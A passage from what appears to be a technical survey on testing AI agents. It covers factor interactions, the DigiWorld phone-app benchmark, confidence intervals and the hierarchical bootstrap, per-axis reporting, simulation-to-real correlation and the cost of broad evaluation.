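If either of two changes alone lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, each cuts it by a third. Making both changes should then lower it to 40% if they don't interact. A fall to 20% would show that the combination adds difficulty of its own.

Evidence from learned systems is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation and found that most pairs had no compounding effect. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that robots generally had more trouble combining factor values that differed more from those in the basic training setup. On desktops, *OpenApps* showed a clear two-factor interaction, in which the dark theme disabled UI-TARS only at the highest resolution.

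Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, tried to predict the effects of larger combinations of changes from smaller ones. For each of five image and language models, they chose three kinds of change, such as blur and brightness, with six levels each, including no change, which gives 216 conditions. They tested the 91 with at most two changes and trained a second model on the results to predict the 125 with all three. Its predictions of average accuracy over groups of conditions were mostly close, but were off by as much as 11 points in a group where all three changes were strong. Adding some tests with all three changes improved the predictions.

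These models gave a single answer to each input, whereas a computer-use agent takes many steps. A notification that appears before the agent saves a file may have a different effect from one that appears afterwards. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as nearly every desktop task does.

Agents also fail at random, so a single test of each pair is less informative. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time but only 50% with one combination of theme and layout. That pair appears once in the 100-desktop design. The tester would expect about ten ordinary failures across the design, and so could learn little from one success or failure at that pair. A theme that alone lowers success to 50% is much easier to detect because it appears on ten desktops, where the tester would expect five failures instead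 of one. The design therefore works well for comparing single values and for finding combinations that always fail. To find less severe interactions, the tester has to repeat the suspicious pairs.

### DigiWorld and its five principles

DigiWorld, the set of simulated phone apps on which the replay script failed, is the most developed example of this kind of test. It has 15 apps and 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending an amount of money to a recipient. Filling in the details gives over 4,300 tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of stored data, ten themes and ten starting states, for a total of more than 3.2 million checked configurations. D'Oro and colleagues built it according to five principles:

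1. *Privileged verification*: the test checks the app's internal data where possible, instead of asking a model to judge a screenshot.
2. *Realistic environments*: the apps look and work like those that people use.
3. *Integrity-checked configurations*: software confirms in advance that each task is possible, fits the stored data and is not already complete.
4. *Sandboxed execution*: the environment needs no outside services and can return to any chosen starting state.
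5. *Multifactorial variability*: content, appearance and starting state vary independently.

The DigiWorld paper rated ten other tests against its five criteria and found that none fully met all of them. OSWorld met the first, second and fourth, partly met the third and did not meet the fifth. The comparison favours DigiWorld, since the same researchers wrote the criteria and built the test to satisfy them. DigiWorld's apps are imitations, while OSWorld uses real programs.

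The third principle matters more as the number of combinations grows, because nobody can inspect millions of them by hand. DigiWorld fills in task details from the loaded data, so "the most recent transaction" refers to one that exists. It excludes money transfers when the account balance is too low. It also runs the final check on the starting state and removes any configuration that already passes.

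These checks do not show that a person could complete every task on the resulting screen. For example, large text in a small window might push a necessary button out of reach. Arif and colleagues found a similar problem with images: some became unrecognizable after several changes. A tester can ask people to attempt a random sample of tasks. If they complete every task in a sample of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the configurations are impossible.

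Removing impossible combinations also changes what "every pair" means. A tester who reports coverage should say which combinations were left out and why.

The 3.2 million configurations come from only 15 apps. They make memorized clicks far less useful, but they provide much less evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar programs than one might expect from their number.

### How certain a success rate is

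Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of R attempts on one configuration. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R). After three successes in three attempts, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though three attempts can't show that the agent always succeeds. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulations with three attempts, this interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time.

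They recommend the *Wilson interval*, which is

(p̂ + z²/2R ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)) / (1 + z²/R),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every attempt succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to R/(R + z²).

| Result | Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 56% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

An agent needs 73 successes in a row to bring the lower limit to 95%.

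The meaning of the interval depends on how the tester chose the attempts. If an agent makes 20 attempts on one desktop and all 20 succeed, the result supports a success rate of at least 84% on that desktop. If the tester instead draws 20 desktops at random and runs one attempt on each, 20 successes support the same limit for the average over the whole population of desktops. The second test takes the same number of runs and gives more information about how the agent will perform for users, although it can't separate differences between desktops from differences between attempts.

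An early experiment in *AndroidWorld* shows the danger of testing with only one configuration. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo failed some tasks in every attempt with one fixed set of task details, but completed the same kinds of task fairly often when details such as the expense category were different.

The Wilson interval assumes independent attempts, but a benchmark contains groups of related results. An agent that can't find an app's search page will fail every scenario that needs it. D'Oro and colleagues therefore use a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

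1. Within each app, draw the same number of scenarios as in the original test, allowing repeats.
2. Within each chosen scenario, draw configurations in the same way.
3. Within each configuration, draw attempts.
4. Calculate each app's average and then the average over apps.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

They tested the method on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

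| What the bootstrap resampled | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Scenarios matter so much because they differ greatly in difficulty. The simulation used a standard deviation of 25 points between scenarios in the same app. With 15 apps and eight scenarios in each, this adds an uncertainty of about 2.3 points (25/√120) to the overall score, while the thousands of attempts add only about half a point. Reducing the larger figure requires more scenarios, not more attempts at the same ones.

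The full method can also produce intervals that are too wide. In another simulation, with much smaller differences between scenarios, its intervals contained the true value every time, while intervals from resampling only attempts contained it 60% of the time.

Even the full interval covers only the average over the 15 tested apps, because the method does not resample apps. To generalize beyond them, the tester would have to treat the 15 apps as a sample too. If success varied between apps with a standard deviation of 15 points, choosing 15 apps at random would add a standard error of nearly 4 points.

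### Reporting results by axis

A policy can rank well overall and still almost always fail under one kind of variation. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy that ranked fourth of 14 on LIBERO-Plus overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved. Anyone planning to mount the camera differently would need that success rate as well as the overall score.

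The overall score also depends on how many tests each axis has. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% across 10,030 variants. If more of those variants had involved changes this policy handled poorly, the second score would have been lower even though the policy was the same.

A tester should therefore report the success rate for each value on each axis, with an interval. In the 100-desktop design, every theme appears once with every layout and once with every data set, so one theme can't score higher just because it came with easier layouts or data sets.

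Along with the mean, the report should give either the worst group's success rate, which worst-group training is meant to raise, or a low quantile such as the tenth percentile across desktops. At least 90% of desktops have a success rate at or above the tenth percentile. In the earlier example of ten program versions, agents A and B both average 90%, but A's success rate on its worst version is 90% and B's is 0%.

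Chance can make the worst result look worse than it is. If an agent's true success rate is 80% on each of 20 desktops and the tester makes five attempts on each, there is a 70% chance that at least one desktop will show a success rate of 40% or less. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the attempts to identify the worst desktop and the other half to measure the agent's success rate there. Low quantiles have the same problem and need several attempts per desktop.

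### Whether simulated results predict real ones

A test may cover many conditions precisely and still favour the wrong agent if its desktops differ from real ones. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for robots in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, ran nine navigation policies in both places, and calculated the correlation between the simulated and real results:

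r = Cov(simulated score, real score) / (σ_sim × σ_real),

where the σs are standard deviations across policies. A value of 1 means that the real scores rise in exact proportion to differences in the simulated ones.

With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the real robot was only 0.18. The policies had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which the simulator allowed but a real robot could not do. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. With only nine policies, a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval for that figure, roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

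Because correlation ignores a constant gap, even a perfect value would not tell users how often an agent will succeed.

A later study of robot arms, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), by Li, Hsu and colleagues, adds a measure of how serious ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. It then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three agents have real success rates of 70%, 68% and 40%. If the simulator reverses the first two, the average is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or 1.3 points. If it reverses the last two, the average is (0 + 28 + 28)/3, or 18.7 points.

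The same check on desktops would need perhaps ten agents, each attempting the same tasks in simulation and on consenting users' computers. The tester could use new accounts and copies of files so that mistakes would do no harm. The agents should have fairly similar ability, since almost any simulator can rank a very strong model above a very weak one. The tester should also compare how much scores drop on each axis in simulation and on real computers. If a dark theme lowers an agent's score by 15 points in simulation but has no effect on real computers, the simulated theme may be unrealistic.

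No one seems to have published a comparison like this for desktop agents. The closest evidence is from MobileGym, which tested one model on a simulated phone and a real one, before and after training. The improvement carried over to the real phone, but two versions of one model aren't enough to show whether the simulator ranks different agents correctly.

### The cost of broad testing

D'Oro and colleagues estimate that sampling DigiWorld requires 7,740 attempts per model, 20 for each scenario, which take a few hours with many copies running in parallel. Testing each of the 3.2 million configurations just once would require more than 400 times as many attempts.

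Desktop tests can take more time because the tasks are longer. A tester with 30 held-out programs and 100 conditions for each would need 3,000 runs. Running 50 at a time takes ten hours if each run lasts ten minutes, and 60 hours if each lasts an hour, as it might for workflows like those in OSWorld 2.0. Preparing the programs and checking the tasks may take more work than running the agent.

A tester can save money by first running each condition in the covering array once, then repeating the conditions the agent failed, perhaps 20 times each, to separate lasting weaknesses from bad luck. The repeats can't go into the overall average, because the tester chose those conditions after seeing the agent fail them. If the developer uses the results to improve the agent, the next overall score should come from a new random sample, preferably with some programs that neither the developer nor the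 agent has seen.
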